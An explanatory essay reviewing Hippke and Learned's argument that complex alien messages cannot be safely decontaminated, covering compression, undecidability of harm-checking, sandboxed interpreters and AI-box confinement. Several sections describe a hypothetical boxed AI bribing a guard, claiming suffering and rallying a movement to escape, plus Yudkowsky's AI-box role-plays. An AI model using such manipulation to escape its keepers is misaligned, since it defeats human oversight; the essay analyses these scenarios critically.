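# Hippke and Learned's argument that alien messages cannot be safely decontaminated

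## What do Hippke and Learned claim, and where does the idea come from?

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to find signs of technological life elsewhere in the universe, mainly by using radio telescopes to listen for artificial signals. Nobody has found one. Scientists and novelists have wondered for decades what a message might contain, and a small part of their writing is about the danger that a message could do damage on Earth even if its senders never came here.

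Michael Hippke, an astronomer at Sonneberg Observatory in Germany, and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii, stated this worry most bluntly in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018). They argue that nobody can decontaminate a complex message from space with certainty. Decontamination is any procedure meant to remove or neutralise what is harmful in a message before people use it. A complex message is one that people cannot practically study as printed text or pictures, so they need a computer to unpack, display or run it. Hippke and Learned think no precaution is enough, including the obvious one of quarantine, which means studying the message only on machines cut off from all others.

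*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* is a three-page paper, the ninth in a series by Hippke. Hippke and Learned posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 6 February 2018 with the note "comments welcome". It does not seem to have been published in a journal, since the Astrophysics Data System, a catalogue of astronomy papers, lists it as an e-print and gives no journal. Most steps of the argument get a paragraph, and some get a sentence.

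### Forerunners

The idea is more than half a century older than the paper. In 1961, a year after the first radio search for alien signals, the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a serial by the astrophysicist Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot. In it, scientists pick up a signal with instructions for an advanced computer and build the machine. The computer then gives them instructions for making a living being, Andromeda, whom it plans to use to take over humanity (Cooper 2026, *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*). The threat ends when one of the scientists takes an axe to the machine and Andromeda burns the copies of the message.

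In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described an alien message that itself contains an artificial intelligence. Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* summarises the scenario, in which people download an AI that promises its owners new opportunities. The AI deceives them, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys them, and uses the planet's resources to transmit copies to other planets. Like a virus, a program can spread this way without any hostility towards humanity.

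Brad Ideas' *Can we run an Alien AI?*, a blog post with comments from March 2005, discusses whether people who received an alien program could keep it locked up. It applies to the program an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that people cannot keep something much smarter than themselves in a box, however firmly they resolve to. The post covers, in a few paragraphs, most of the argument Hippke and Learned made in 2018.

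Hippke and Learned cite none of these. The forerunner they cite is Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory near Chicago, who had also written a novel on the theme, *The Siren Stars*, with Nancy Carrigan. He raised the matter at a conference in 2002 and set it out in the proceedings in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004). A second paper, "Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?", followed in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006.

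Scientists already took seriously the remote chance that a sample from Mars might carry a dangerous microbe, and they had discussed how to handle one. Carrigan wanted something similar for signals. Space.com's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses* (2003) gives the fullest account of his reasoning. Carrigan noted that about 400 stars lie within 50 light years and that Earth's early broadcasts had already passed them, so a reply could be on its way. A beacon carrying less than a hundred kilobytes, repeated every ten seconds or so, would need few precautions. A galactic library would need more, because its senders would almost certainly compress it, and a compressed message has to carry the instructions for unpacking it.

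Size is a further difficulty, and Carrigan's central warning was that a message could easily be too large for its recipients to discern its intent. He put a desktop operating system at about one gigabyte and an entire education, through graduate school, at one to ten, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006). Even present technology could send that much between stars cheaply, but reading it all to find out what it is for would be hard.

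Carrigan made three modest practical proposals: studying a signal on isolated machines, holding a workshop of SETI people and outside experts in computers, languages and signalling, and putting protective measures in place before any real signal arrived. Carrigan complained that the existing SETI protocol mainly guarded against the embarrassment of a premature announcement. Few people were persuaded. In Schneier on Security's *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called alien viruses the most bizarre movie-plot threat to date, and Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, judged the virus hypothesis unsupportable. Carrigan knew the main objection, that alien code could not work on a computer whose design its creators had never seen, and the 2004 paper suggests ways to investigate it.

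Carrigan thought that decontamination was both necessary and worth attempting. Hippke and Learned agree that it is necessary but argue that it can never fully succeed.

### A message that fits on paper

Their argument does not cover every message. Hippke and Learned distinguish the harm a message can do through its meaning from the harm it can do to or through a computer. A one-line threat to make the sun explode tomorrow could cause panic whether or not it was true. A longer text could demoralise a culture; they mention the debate over whether the Bible destroyed the Roman Empire. This kind of harm doesn't require a computer to run anything, so scanning for viruses would not prevent it. Secrecy might help if only one observatory received the message, and only once. If the signal repeats, amateurs can pick it up too, and in any case the Declaration of Principles, the voluntary rules for handling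 a SETI detection, calls for discoverers to share their recordings.

Hippke and Learned cite the SETI Decrypt Challenge as an example of a message that is harmless in the technical sense. On 26 April 2016, René Heller, an astronomer at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, posted a string of 1,902,341 zeros and ones on Twitter and Facebook and asked people to treat it as a message from a source 50 light years away (Heller 2017, *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*).

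The length is the first clue, because it has exactly three prime factors:

1,902,341 = 7 × 359 × 757

This suggests seven pages, each 359 dots wide and 757 dots high. A solver can break the string into lines of 359 characters in an ordinary text editor, which gives 5,299 lines, and cut these into seven blocks of 757. Drawing each 1 as a black dot and each 0 as a white one turns the blocks into pages. The first is a frame that marks the page size. The second counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers, so that the reader learns how the senders write numbers. The other four show a sine curve, one of the aliens, their transmitter, and a group of astronomical bodies.

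The pictures also include measurements. A binary number above the alien, equal to about 6.048 × 10³⁴, gives its height in units of a length that any physicist could calculate from the constants of nature. That length is about 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ metres in Heller's version, so the alien is 2.45 metres tall. A second number gives its lifetime, 180 years, in the same way. Heller had received 66 correct solutions by the deadline in June, the first within a day or so.

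This message contains no code to run. Once someone has found the page width, the rest takes only inspection and arithmetic, and Hippke and Learned are right that people could do it on paper. But this is a favorable example, because Heller designed the message to be easy to read and posted it to everyone at once. About half of the correct solvers had help from public discussion, and a message with a harmful meaning would spread just as fast.

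### The argument in five steps

Everything beyond easily printable images and plain text falls under the main argument. Hippke and Learned do not number their premises, but they come to this:

1. **Receivers cannot know the senders' intentions.** There may be few malicious civilisations, but a malicious message is cheaper to send than a fleet of battleships.
2. **A complex message needs a computer.** It may contain large diagrams, equations and algorithms, and it may be in compressed form. Nobody can carry out billions of unpacking steps by hand.
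3. **Using the computer may mean running the senders' code.** The instructions for unpacking a compressed message are themselves a program.
4. **Quarantine fails if that code is a capable AI.** Sooner or later it will persuade or trick somebody into letting it out.
5. **An AI that escapes could cause human extinction,** or some other catastrophe from which there is no recovery.

It follows that people who insist on certainty must destroy a complex message without running it.

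In their case for the first premise, Hippke and Learned concede that others have argued a sustainable civilisation is unlikely to be harmful. Their source, *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011), is slightly more guarded. It argues that a sustainable civilisation is less likely to do harm than one that expands exponentially, but could well be both sustainable and harmful. It also says that nobody can know how contact will go until it happens, which supports the first premise because that premise requires only ignorance.

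Hippke and Learned illustrate the third premise with TeX, a typesetting system that mathematicians use to write formulas. Even a short equation in TeX is hard to read until a computer has laid it out. But TeX is also Turing-complete, which means that it can express any computation, given enough time and memory. A file that looks like a page of mathematics is therefore a program, and somebody could hide a virus in it. Aliens are unlikely to write in TeX, so the compression example is better, because in that case the message itself has to supply the method of unpacking.

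For the fourth premise, Hippke and Learned imagine a different message, which opens with "We are friends. The galactic library is attached." The library is an AI that will learn human languages and answer questions, and the message includes instructions for running it. A government group keeps the message secret, builds a computer on the moon to run the AI, and surrounds the machine with any safety devices the reader chooses, even remote-controlled fusion bombs. Writers on AI safety call this an AI box, an isolated computer with only a narrow channel to people. The AI then begins to bargain. It offers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10 per cent more computing capacity, and it offers to cure a guard's dying daughter. News of the AI leaks out, and a movement forms to set it free.

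The TeX file and the library on the moon pose different dangers. Code hidden in the TeX file might run without anyone noticing. With the library, everybody knows that the message is a program, and people run it and talk to it on purpose, because otherwise, as Hippke and Learned say themselves, the experiment would have no point. The two cases call for different precautions, and somebody could reject one and still worry about the other. The title claims that decontamination is impossible in general, so both arguments have to hold.

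The claim also depends on the words "with certainty". Hippke and Learned argue that a complex message carries some risk and that no procedure can reduce that risk to zero. They don't try to show that such a message is probably dangerous, or that careful handling would probably fail within the first ten years.

### Destroy it or read it?

The abstract ends with the sentence "Complex messages would need to be destroyed in the risk averse case." Yet in the paper's last paragraph, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read an incoming message, because they consider the risk very small and the potential benefit very large. The two statements are consistent, since the first applies only to people who will accept no risk at all, and Hippke and Learned will accept some. But someone who reads only the abstract will come away with the opposite of their advice. They give little support for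 that advice. They don't estimate the risk or the benefit, and say only that a friendly sender may be much more likely than a hostile one and that membership of a galactic network might be worth a good deal.

The press mostly reported the alarming half of the argument. The Independent's *Messages received from aliens could ruin life on Earth, scientists warn* opened with the claim that it would be safest to discard such messages unread, and only near the end mentioned the advice to open them. A Sputnik story in Space Daily, *Astrophysicists Warn Us Against Opening Malicious E.T. Messages* (2018), wrongly reported a "high chance" of hazardous content. In *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, a sceptical reply from the SETI Institute, Shostak (2018) made fun of the virus and the exploding sun but mentioned neither the AI on the moon nor the closing advice. Cooper, writing eight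 years later, correctly reported that Hippke and Learned advise reading the message anyway.

Universe Today's *If We Receive a Message From Aliens, Should We Delete it* left the advice out too, although its reporter had emailed both men, and ended with a joke about hitting delete. Learned replied that he saw no compelling reason to assume that aliens are benevolent, and asked whether any society had ever benefited from meeting a technologically advanced invader. Hippke thought it overwhelmingly likely that a message would be positive, but asked whether the reader would accept a 1 per cent chance of death for a 99 per cent chance of a cure for all diseases. If the 1 per cent were meant as an estimate of the risk, many people would not call it very small.

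Hippke's unhedged advice concerns messages that humans send, and the paper makes the same recommendation, which is to transmit no code. Humans could instead send a plain-text encyclopedia, or pictures or music in a simple format, so that the receivers would not need an advanced computer to read them. In 2006, a reader commenting at Centauri Dreams proposed a similar rule for judging messages we receive. The reader argued that considerate senders would see the receivers' problem and keep their messages simple, so a complex message should arouse suspicion. This test would probably be unreliable, because humans have designed a complex message themselves, presumably without meaning harm. Turchin describes this message, CosmicOS, which aliens are supposed to understand mainly by running it as a computer program.

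## Can a message be read without running harmful code?

Hippke and Learned's second premise is that a complex message needs a computer, and their third is that the computer may have to run the senders' code. They support these premises with three examples: TeX, large diagrams and algorithms, and compression. They concede that people could in principle examine any message on paper, but they say a computer is often much more convenient.

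The diagrams justify using a computer but not running alien code. If each page of Heller's puzzle had a billion dots, people would need a program to draw the dots and a screen to view them, but they could write the program themselves.

Nobody has to run alien code in the TeX example either, because a TeX file is ordinary text that anyone can open in an editor. The raw TeX equation that Hippke and Learned print is ugly, but a patient mathematician can read it. Someone who feared hidden code could also write a small program that draws formulas and ignores every other command.

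Compression is a much better reason to include programs in a message. In *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, McConnell (2021) gives the example of a photograph of the Earth that shrinks from 27 megabytes to 12.9 with no loss, and to about 0.4 if the senders accept a poorer picture. But compressed data look like random numbers, and receivers would have almost no chance of guessing the method. The senders would have to explain it, and a program is a precise way to do so. McConnell, a communication systems engineer, would be surprised if a real message contained no programs. The third premise is therefore plausible for compressed messages, though Hippke and Learned's other two examples do little to support it.

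### Infection by accident

Alien code might run on a human computer without anyone intending it, because data can sometimes compromise the machine that stores them. In 2005 Marcus Leech tried to estimate the odds of this. He was a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, according to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). At the time, the SETI@home project was sending radio telescope data to millions of personal computers that such code might have infected.

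Leech considered a common kind of attack, the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data. If it fails to check how long the data are, any excess spills into neighbouring memory, which holds the address of the instruction the program will go to next. An attacker replaces this address with one that points into the attacker's data, which the computer then runs as instructions.

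Human attackers do this by studying the target program in detail. Aliens many light years away couldn't, and they also couldn't try something, see what happened and adjust. Leech was otherwise generous to them. The calculation assumes that they have worked out that humans use binary, eight-bit bytes and addresses of about 32 bits, that the astronomers record every bit of the signal, and that the astronomers run their software with full control over the computer. The aliens still have to guess three things:

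- **The arrangement of the memory.** Leech allows 10⁸ possibilities.
- **The address to put in.** There are about 10⁹ candidates, so a trial gets this far about once in 10¹⁷. Sending that many trials at ten kilobytes a second would take about 80 million years.
- **The virus itself.** Leech supposes that it needs 800 bytes, half to spread and half to destroy. Of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length, perhaps 10⁹ would work.

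Together these give one success in about 10²⁰⁰⁸ trials. Leech's count of the sequences is too high, because a byte has 256 possible values:

256⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁹²⁷

10¹⁹²⁷ ÷ 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10¹⁹³⁵

The corrected figure is one in about 10¹⁹³⁵, which is just as negligible. Most of the inputs are guesses, but better guesses would barely improve the odds. If a trillion times as many viruses worked, the exponent would fall from 1935 to 1923. A shorter virus would improve the odds more, but even Slammer, a real worm that did nothing except spread, took up 376 bytes, and there are about 10⁹⁰⁵ sequences of that length.

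The calculation depends on the senders not knowing how our computers work. Hippke and Learned mention that a message might also come from an alien probe in the solar system, and a probe that had listened to Earth's computer networks for years could do much better than guess. For a signal from another star, Leech's conclusion seems sound.

Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute had already made a simpler objection in 2003. He told reporters that SETI radio experiments averaged the signals they received, and so lost any message with a high information content. iTnews' *ET could hack internet* reported that he compared this to a "microbe filter". This fairly answers the worry about SETI@home, but it applies only to the search. After a detection, astronomers would presumably want the message itself and would record the signal without averaging it.

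### Running the code on purpose

Leech's odds are so long because the senders have to guess how human computers work. They can avoid guessing by teaching the receivers a programming language and leaving them to build something that runs it.

McConnell explains how the lessons might go. The message starts with sums in which one symbol is unknown:

1 ? 1 = 2

1 ? 2 = 3

4 ? 0 = 4

The reader soon sees that the symbol means addition. Senders can teach the rest of arithmetic in the same way, then comparisons such as "greater than", then choices (if this is true, do that), and then how to store a number and read it back. They also need a way to name a series of steps, so that they can define a function once and reuse it. McConnell's example is the sine of an angle, which a program can approximate with basic arithmetic. A function that unpacks compressed data is longer but uses the same few operations.

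The receivers then write an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in another language. Those instructions can use only the inputs and outputs the receivers allow. The receivers can run a program without understanding what it is for.

Paul Fitzpatrick, then at MIT, wrote a message of this kind, CosmicOS. It uses four different symbols and, according to CosmicOS's *Coding for contact*, is 303,242 symbols long, or about 76 kilobytes. It starts with mathematics and logic and uses them to show how to run programs. Later parts include a model of a simple computer, the chemical elements and a simulation of electronic circuits. Fitzpatrick's idea is that senders can describe real things by sending working models of them.

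The organisers of a programming contest in July 2020 published a message supposedly from aliens, and the contestants deciphered it together. Their joint notes, Message From Space, go through it in 42 parts, from numbers and sums through logic and lists to drawing. The contestants concluded that the last part was an instruction to run a program called "galaxy". One participant, in *ICFPC 2020* (2020), describes starting to write an interpreter on the Sunday morning and having the program working by Monday afternoon, with help from an outline the organisers had posted. Galaxy contained tutorials, small games and space battles, which people discovered mostly by running it and clicking on things. It also needed to exchange data with the organisers' server, so contestants who had little idea what it did connected it to the internet. They knew that humans had written it, and might have been more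 careful with a real message.

Code is of little use to anyone without a primer that introduces its language. Engadget's *Hitting the Books* (2019) reports that humans sent a chatbot called Ella, written in Visual Basic .NET, into space in 2003 with no such introduction. If a message does include a primer, Leech's calculation no longer applies, because the receivers do all the work of fitting the code to their machines. Clive Robinson pointed this out in a comment on Schneier's blog post *Malware from Space* (2018).

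### Could receivers check the code first?

People who mean to run the code will want to know beforehand whether it is harmful. This question is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Hippke and Learned could have cited this result, which applies to programs of every kind, but they don't mention it. They base their claim of impossibility on an AI's powers of persuasion.

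The proof is short. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, put it roughly like this:

1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect harm-checker, an algorithm that takes any program and always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether running it would do harm.
2. Take any program P. Build a new program Q that first runs P, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
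3. Q gets to the harmful part only if P finishes. So Q is harmful if P finishes and harmless if P runs for ever.
4. Anybody could therefore find out whether P finishes by giving Q to the checker.
5. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can find this out for every program. So there is no perfect harm-checker.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does damage if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is easy to understand, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps without finding such a number, but a longer run could still find one.

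Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result beyond harm to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that questions about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, remain decidable. Fred Cohen, who introduced computer viruses as a research subject in *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), argued more directly that no virus detector can be perfect. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* he describes a program that runs the detector on itself. The program does nothing if the detector classes it as a virus and infects other programs if the detector passes it, so the detector is wrong either way.

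These theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, but someone with one message to read doesn't need one. Many individual programs can be proved safe. A program that loads a number and returns it, for example, is plainly harmless. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that engineers can even build an unlimited number of provably safe AI systems by combining parts already proved safe in ways that preserve the proofs. This is more useful to builders than to receivers, who have to deal with whatever program arrives.

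Receivers can, however, refuse to run any program that they cannot prove safe. A checker that enforces this rule never passes a harmful program. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system that vets small extension programs before they run in the core of an operating system. Such a checker also rejects some harmless programs, which in this case might mean losing part of a galactic library. Considerate senders could reduce the loss by enclosing a proof of safety with each program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But the proof could cover only precise conditions, such as never using a forbidden instruction, and nobody has a precise definition of harm to humanity.

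Receivers can also set a time limit. Whether a program does something forbidden within its first billion steps is decidable, because one can run it for that long in isolation. If people then switch the program off, it doesn't matter what it would have done later. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Without a limit, the question is still decidable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite. But a checker may have to go through every state the machine can be in, and 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

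A short time limit can miss unsafe programs. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of eight steps missed about 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but a test of 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length. This is only mildly reassuring, because a malicious sender doesn't write programs at random and could easily write one that waits until the test is over. However, a trick like Cohen's requires the sender to know which checker the receivers will use, which a sender many light years away cannot know.

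Alfonseca and colleagues think none of this helps with a superintelligence. They say that proofs of safety are available only for very restricted programs, and that a superintelligence would be useful because it had no such restrictions and took in the state of the whole world. They may well be right, but a program that unpacks pictures doesn't need to know the state of the world.

### What can the code do once it runs?

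Hippke and Learned infer the danger of a malicious virus from the fact that TeX is Turing-complete. This inference has a gap, because a computation is harmless until something connects it to the world. The undecidability proof also depends on isolated computation being harmless. In step 2, P may be any program, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume that running P does no harm because it is sealed off. All the harm comes from an additional instruction that acts on people. If the interpreter has no such instruction, Q can't do harm either.

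Ordinary TeX software lets a document read and write files, which a malicious document could abuse. A version without file access could still carry out any computation, but it could only produce pages or run for ever. Web browsers rely on the same principle when they run untrusted code in a format called WebAssembly. *WADE* (2026) explains that a WebAssembly program can interact with its surroundings only through functions that the host provides.

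Interpreters have bugs, and a bug may let a program do things the interpreter's builders never meant to allow. The senders can't know about the bug in advance, but a running program can try things and react to the results. Leech's odds don't apply here, because they are for blind attackers, who get no such feedback. The program's output can also be dangerous. *Walma* (Günzel and Davi, 2026) notes that the host of a WebAssembly program tends to trust the data it gets back, and cites a study that found thousands of websites passing such data on in unsafe ways. So receivers should keep the interpreter small and simple, and treat its output with as much suspicion as the message.

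Both precautions are fairly easy to take with a decompressor. Archivists face a similar problem to the aliens', because their readers may live decades later, without today's software. Ford, in *VXA*, proposes storing the unpacking program in the archive with the compressed files. A reader loads this program into a virtual machine, a simulated computer, then feeds it the compressed data and collects the output. The program can't open files, use a network, communicate with the user or check the time. Ford concludes that if the virtual machine works correctly, the worst a malicious unpacking program can do is garble its own output. The isolation usually slows unpacking by less than 15 per cent. Ford's six unpacking programs take up between 26 and 130 kilobytes each. People could probably study an alien program of that size line by line, or write their own version of it, even if the library it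 unpacked were far too large to read.

If the unpacking program receives only the message and the computer adds nothing random, the message alone determines the output. So even if malicious senders hid an AI in the program to compose the pictures to suit its own ends, they could have computed the same pictures themselves and sent them uncompressed. The pictures may still do harm through their meaning, as any message may, but unpacking them adds nothing to that danger. It helps if the output is a plain grid of dots, because a simple viewer can display any such grid safely.

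Hippke and Learned promise to explain why isolated machines are insufficient for compressed messages, but they discuss only the AI on the moon in their story. That AI is a library that answers questions, so people have to talk to it, whereas a decompressor is useful without any conversation. If the unpacked pages contain another program, people can stop and decide whether to run that too. The decision would be much harder if the program were an AI like the one in the story, because cutting it off from all conversation would make it useless.

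## Could an alien AI be kept in an isolated computer?

An AI that answers questions has to talk to somebody, and Hippke and Learned's fourth premise is that it will eventually get free by doing so. They assume that a message can carry an AI.

### Can a message carry an AI?

Today's AI systems consist mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the system responds well. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion of them, and Mistral released them for anyone to download in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size comes to

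10¹² × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits

How long this takes to send depends on the data rate. In the debate over Carrigan's warning, Leech accepted Carrigan's figure of 100 kilobits per second, with a dish as large as the one at Arecibo at each end. At that rate the model would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 8 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 2.5 years. Turchin assumes only 100 bits per second, at which it would take about 2,500 years.

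At the slower rate, a model as large as Mistral's would take too long to receive, but a small one would not. Turchin therefore limits the danger to small programs. He has in mind a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a minimal program that can learn and improve itself. Carrigan thought a human mind would take up about a gigabyte. A program of that size would take less than a day to receive at the faster rate and 2.5 years at the slower one. Astronomers could record a signal for that long, and if it repeated they could fill in the parts they missed. Nobody knows whether such a small program could become smarter than its keepers.

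A small program also leaves the receivers to supply more of the computing and data. Mistral trained its Large 4 model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia AI chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. A seed AI might need a comparable amount of training on the receivers' machines, using data they gave it.

A finished model needs far less. Large 4 uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time, so it performs roughly 10¹¹ arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces, and it needs about a terabyte of memory. A government could easily afford this on Earth, though getting the hardware to the Moon would be harder. An alien AI might need much more, and an interpreter would slow it down further. Turchin suggests that the senders could first describe a very simple computer, which would then produce the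 description of a faster one.

A message could carry an AI, at least at Carrigan's data rate. But the receivers would control how much computing power it gets, and they could run it slowly enough to study every answer.

### The computer on the Moon

In Hippke and Learned's story, the keepers can set off their fusion bombs at any moment, so the AI gets out by persuading people. It first makes offers to the keepers and to the guard whose daughter is dying. Accepting a small trade seems rational, but then there is no obvious place to stop. The cure for cancer might turn out to be a blueprint for nanobots, microscopic machines that nobody on Earth understands. The AI may also say that it is in terrible pain because of small faults in how people built the box, and Hippke and Learned ask whether it would be ethical to keep it there. If the movement to free it wins a majority, a democratic government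 might be unable to refuse, and they add that dictatorships are eventually overthrown.

The story is right that the bombs protect people from a machine that breaks out but not from keepers who change their minds, because someone has to be willing to set them off. The nanobots also show how isolation could fail, since they could do harm on Earth while the AI was still on the Moon.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. The guard can accept the bargain only if one person can release the AI, and the designers of the box could require several people to agree. The example of dictatorships shows that governments change, but a new government might be just as determined to keep the AI locked up.

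The AI could also be released without copying itself to Earth, because the message it came in is still there. It only has to persuade somebody with access to the recording to run a second copy. Limiting the link to text at 1,000 bits per second would not prevent this, although a trillion-byte program would need about 250 years to copy itself across at that speed. Hippke and Learned assume that only a small group has the message. Turchin thinks that if tens of thousands of people had it, somebody would probably run the program out of curiosity. Putting the computer on the Moon therefore adds less safety than it seems, and the keepers would have to guard the recording as carefully as the machine.

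### Are well-designed boxes useless?

Hippke and Learned also write that "even well-designed boxes are useless" and cite two works in support, but neither work makes a claim that strong.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. The galactic library is supposed to be an AI of this kind. They criticise various methods of controlling an oracle and find considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The library's keepers therefore could not be certain of containing it, though isolating it could still be useful.

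The other citation is to *Security Solutions for Hyperconnectivity and the Internet of Things* (2016), a 347-page book edited by Dawson, Eltayeb and Omar. Hippke and Learned cite the whole book, but they presumably mean its 52-page chapter on confining oracles, *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*, by Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017). The book also covers subjects such as cloud computing, financial regulation and threats to civil aviation.

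Armstrong and Yampolskiy's chapter gives Hippke and Learned more support than the 2012 paper does. It warns that people who talk to an oracle may fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on it, and it concludes that long-term secure confinement is unlikely to be possible. But Armstrong and Yampolskiy also call oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, and they propose a protocol that they hope will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution, so even temporary confinement has some use. The chapter is not independent evidence, because it combines and extends three earlier papers, including the one by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom.

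Armstrong and Yampolskiy also apply a lower standard than Hippke and Learned. They ask whether confinement could reduce the danger enough that running an AI in a box might be reasonable even when running it free would not be. Hippke and Learned ask whether confinement can remove the danger altogether, which a box could easily fail to do even if it met the lower standard.

The best-known evidence that an AI could persuade someone to release it comes from role-play. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI in two private text conversations of at least two hours, each with another person playing the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could simply keep refusing, and Yudkowsky would pay them $10 in the first test or $20 in the second if they did. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more tests, with thousands of dollars at stake. He won the first and lost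 the next two.

These results are hard to interpret. The players agree to reveal only the outcome, so nobody else can examine the arguments that worked, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules he wrote after the first two tests also leave the gatekeeper without some obvious defences. A single gatekeeper makes the decision, must keep talking until time is up and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the cure has arrived and works.

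Other rules make things harder for the AI. It wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it go, so tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a dangerous blueprint does not count. A human also played the AI, and a superhuman one would presumably argue better. The tests suggest that a confident person can give in within a few hours. We can't infer from them how a committee would do, or keepers who were free to end the conversation. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee but left it to others. The rules mention an AI "decoded from an interstellar signal" as a possible setting, if the players discuss it beforehand.

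More systematic evidence now exists on persuasion in general. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that advanced language models out-persuaded people who had a financial incentive to persuade. It also reports that people complied less over repeated interactions, once they had found the AI unreliable. This would help the people guarding an AI on the Moon if they caught it lying, but not if it gave excellent answers for years and deceived them once.

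### Does a small risk of escape become a certainty?

Hippke and Learned also make an argument that doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is. They say that if it has a non-zero chance of escaping in any given period of time, it will eventually escape.

Let p₁ be the chance that the AI escapes in the first period, p₂ the chance that it escapes in the second if it has not escaped before, and so on. The chance that it never escapes is

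(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

As long as each of these chances is below 1, the product, which is the chance of no escape, is zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit. Because 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the product is at most e to the power of minus the sum, which shrinks to zero if the sum keeps growing without limit. If the sum is finite, the chances must eventually fall below one half. For any p up to one half, 1 − p is at least e⁻²ᵖ, so the later factors multiply to something greater than zero, and escape is not certain.

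A non-zero chance of escape in every period therefore does not guarantee that the AI will eventually escape. The outcome also depends on how quickly the chance falls and whether the experiment ever ends. The examples below all start from an illustrative chance of 1 per cent.

| Chance of escape in each period | Chance that the AI escapes |
|---|---|
| 1% every time | 63% within 100 periods, and certain in the end |
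| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 13% within a million periods, and certain in the end |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/4%, 1/8% and so on | About 2%, however long the experiment lasts |
| 1% for 10 periods, after which the experiment ends | 9.6% |

In the second example escape is certain, but it may take so long that the certainty hardly matters.

The risk might fall if the keepers repaired weaknesses in the box and learned to recognise the AI's tricks. It might also rise as guards grow careless, the AI learns more about them, and a campaign for its release gathers support. Most of the events in Hippke and Learned's story would raise the risk, so a constant 1 per cent could be too low for the later years.

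But even if the risk keeps rising, escape is certain only if the experiment continues, and the bombs in the story are there to stop it. The keepers could ask a fixed list of questions and then destroy the computer. They would also have to destroy the recording, but that wouldn't help if the signal were still arriving and others could record it. They might find it hardest to give up a source of cures that was still working.

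If the AI has any chance of escaping in the first period, the experiment is not perfectly safe. Hippke and Learned need the argument about time only for their stronger claim that the AI will eventually escape, and the argument fails to show this unless the risk stays high enough and the experiment never ends. Escape would not necessarily mean extinction. They say that a superior AI might or might not become more powerful than humans and treat them as irrelevant.

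### How an alien AI differs from a human-made one

Most of the literature on AI boxes concerns AI that people build, but an alien AI would be harder to deal with in some ways. Human developers know how they trained their system, can compare it with earlier versions and can retrain it if it behaves badly. Receivers would know only what was in the message. If they questioned the senders, a reply might take decades and could be a lie. Receivers could change the program, but they would not know which changes made it safer, and they could not rely on software to check, because no algorithm can recognise every harmful program.

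In other ways the recipients would be better off. They can decline to run the program. If they do run it, they have a large advantage at the start, because senders in another star system have presumably never seen a human computer or a human language. Human-made language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including much about how people deceive one another, but the alien AI would at first know almost nothing about the people it had to persuade. For example, it could not offer to cure a guard's daughter of cancer until it had learned that the guard had a daughter and what cancer was.

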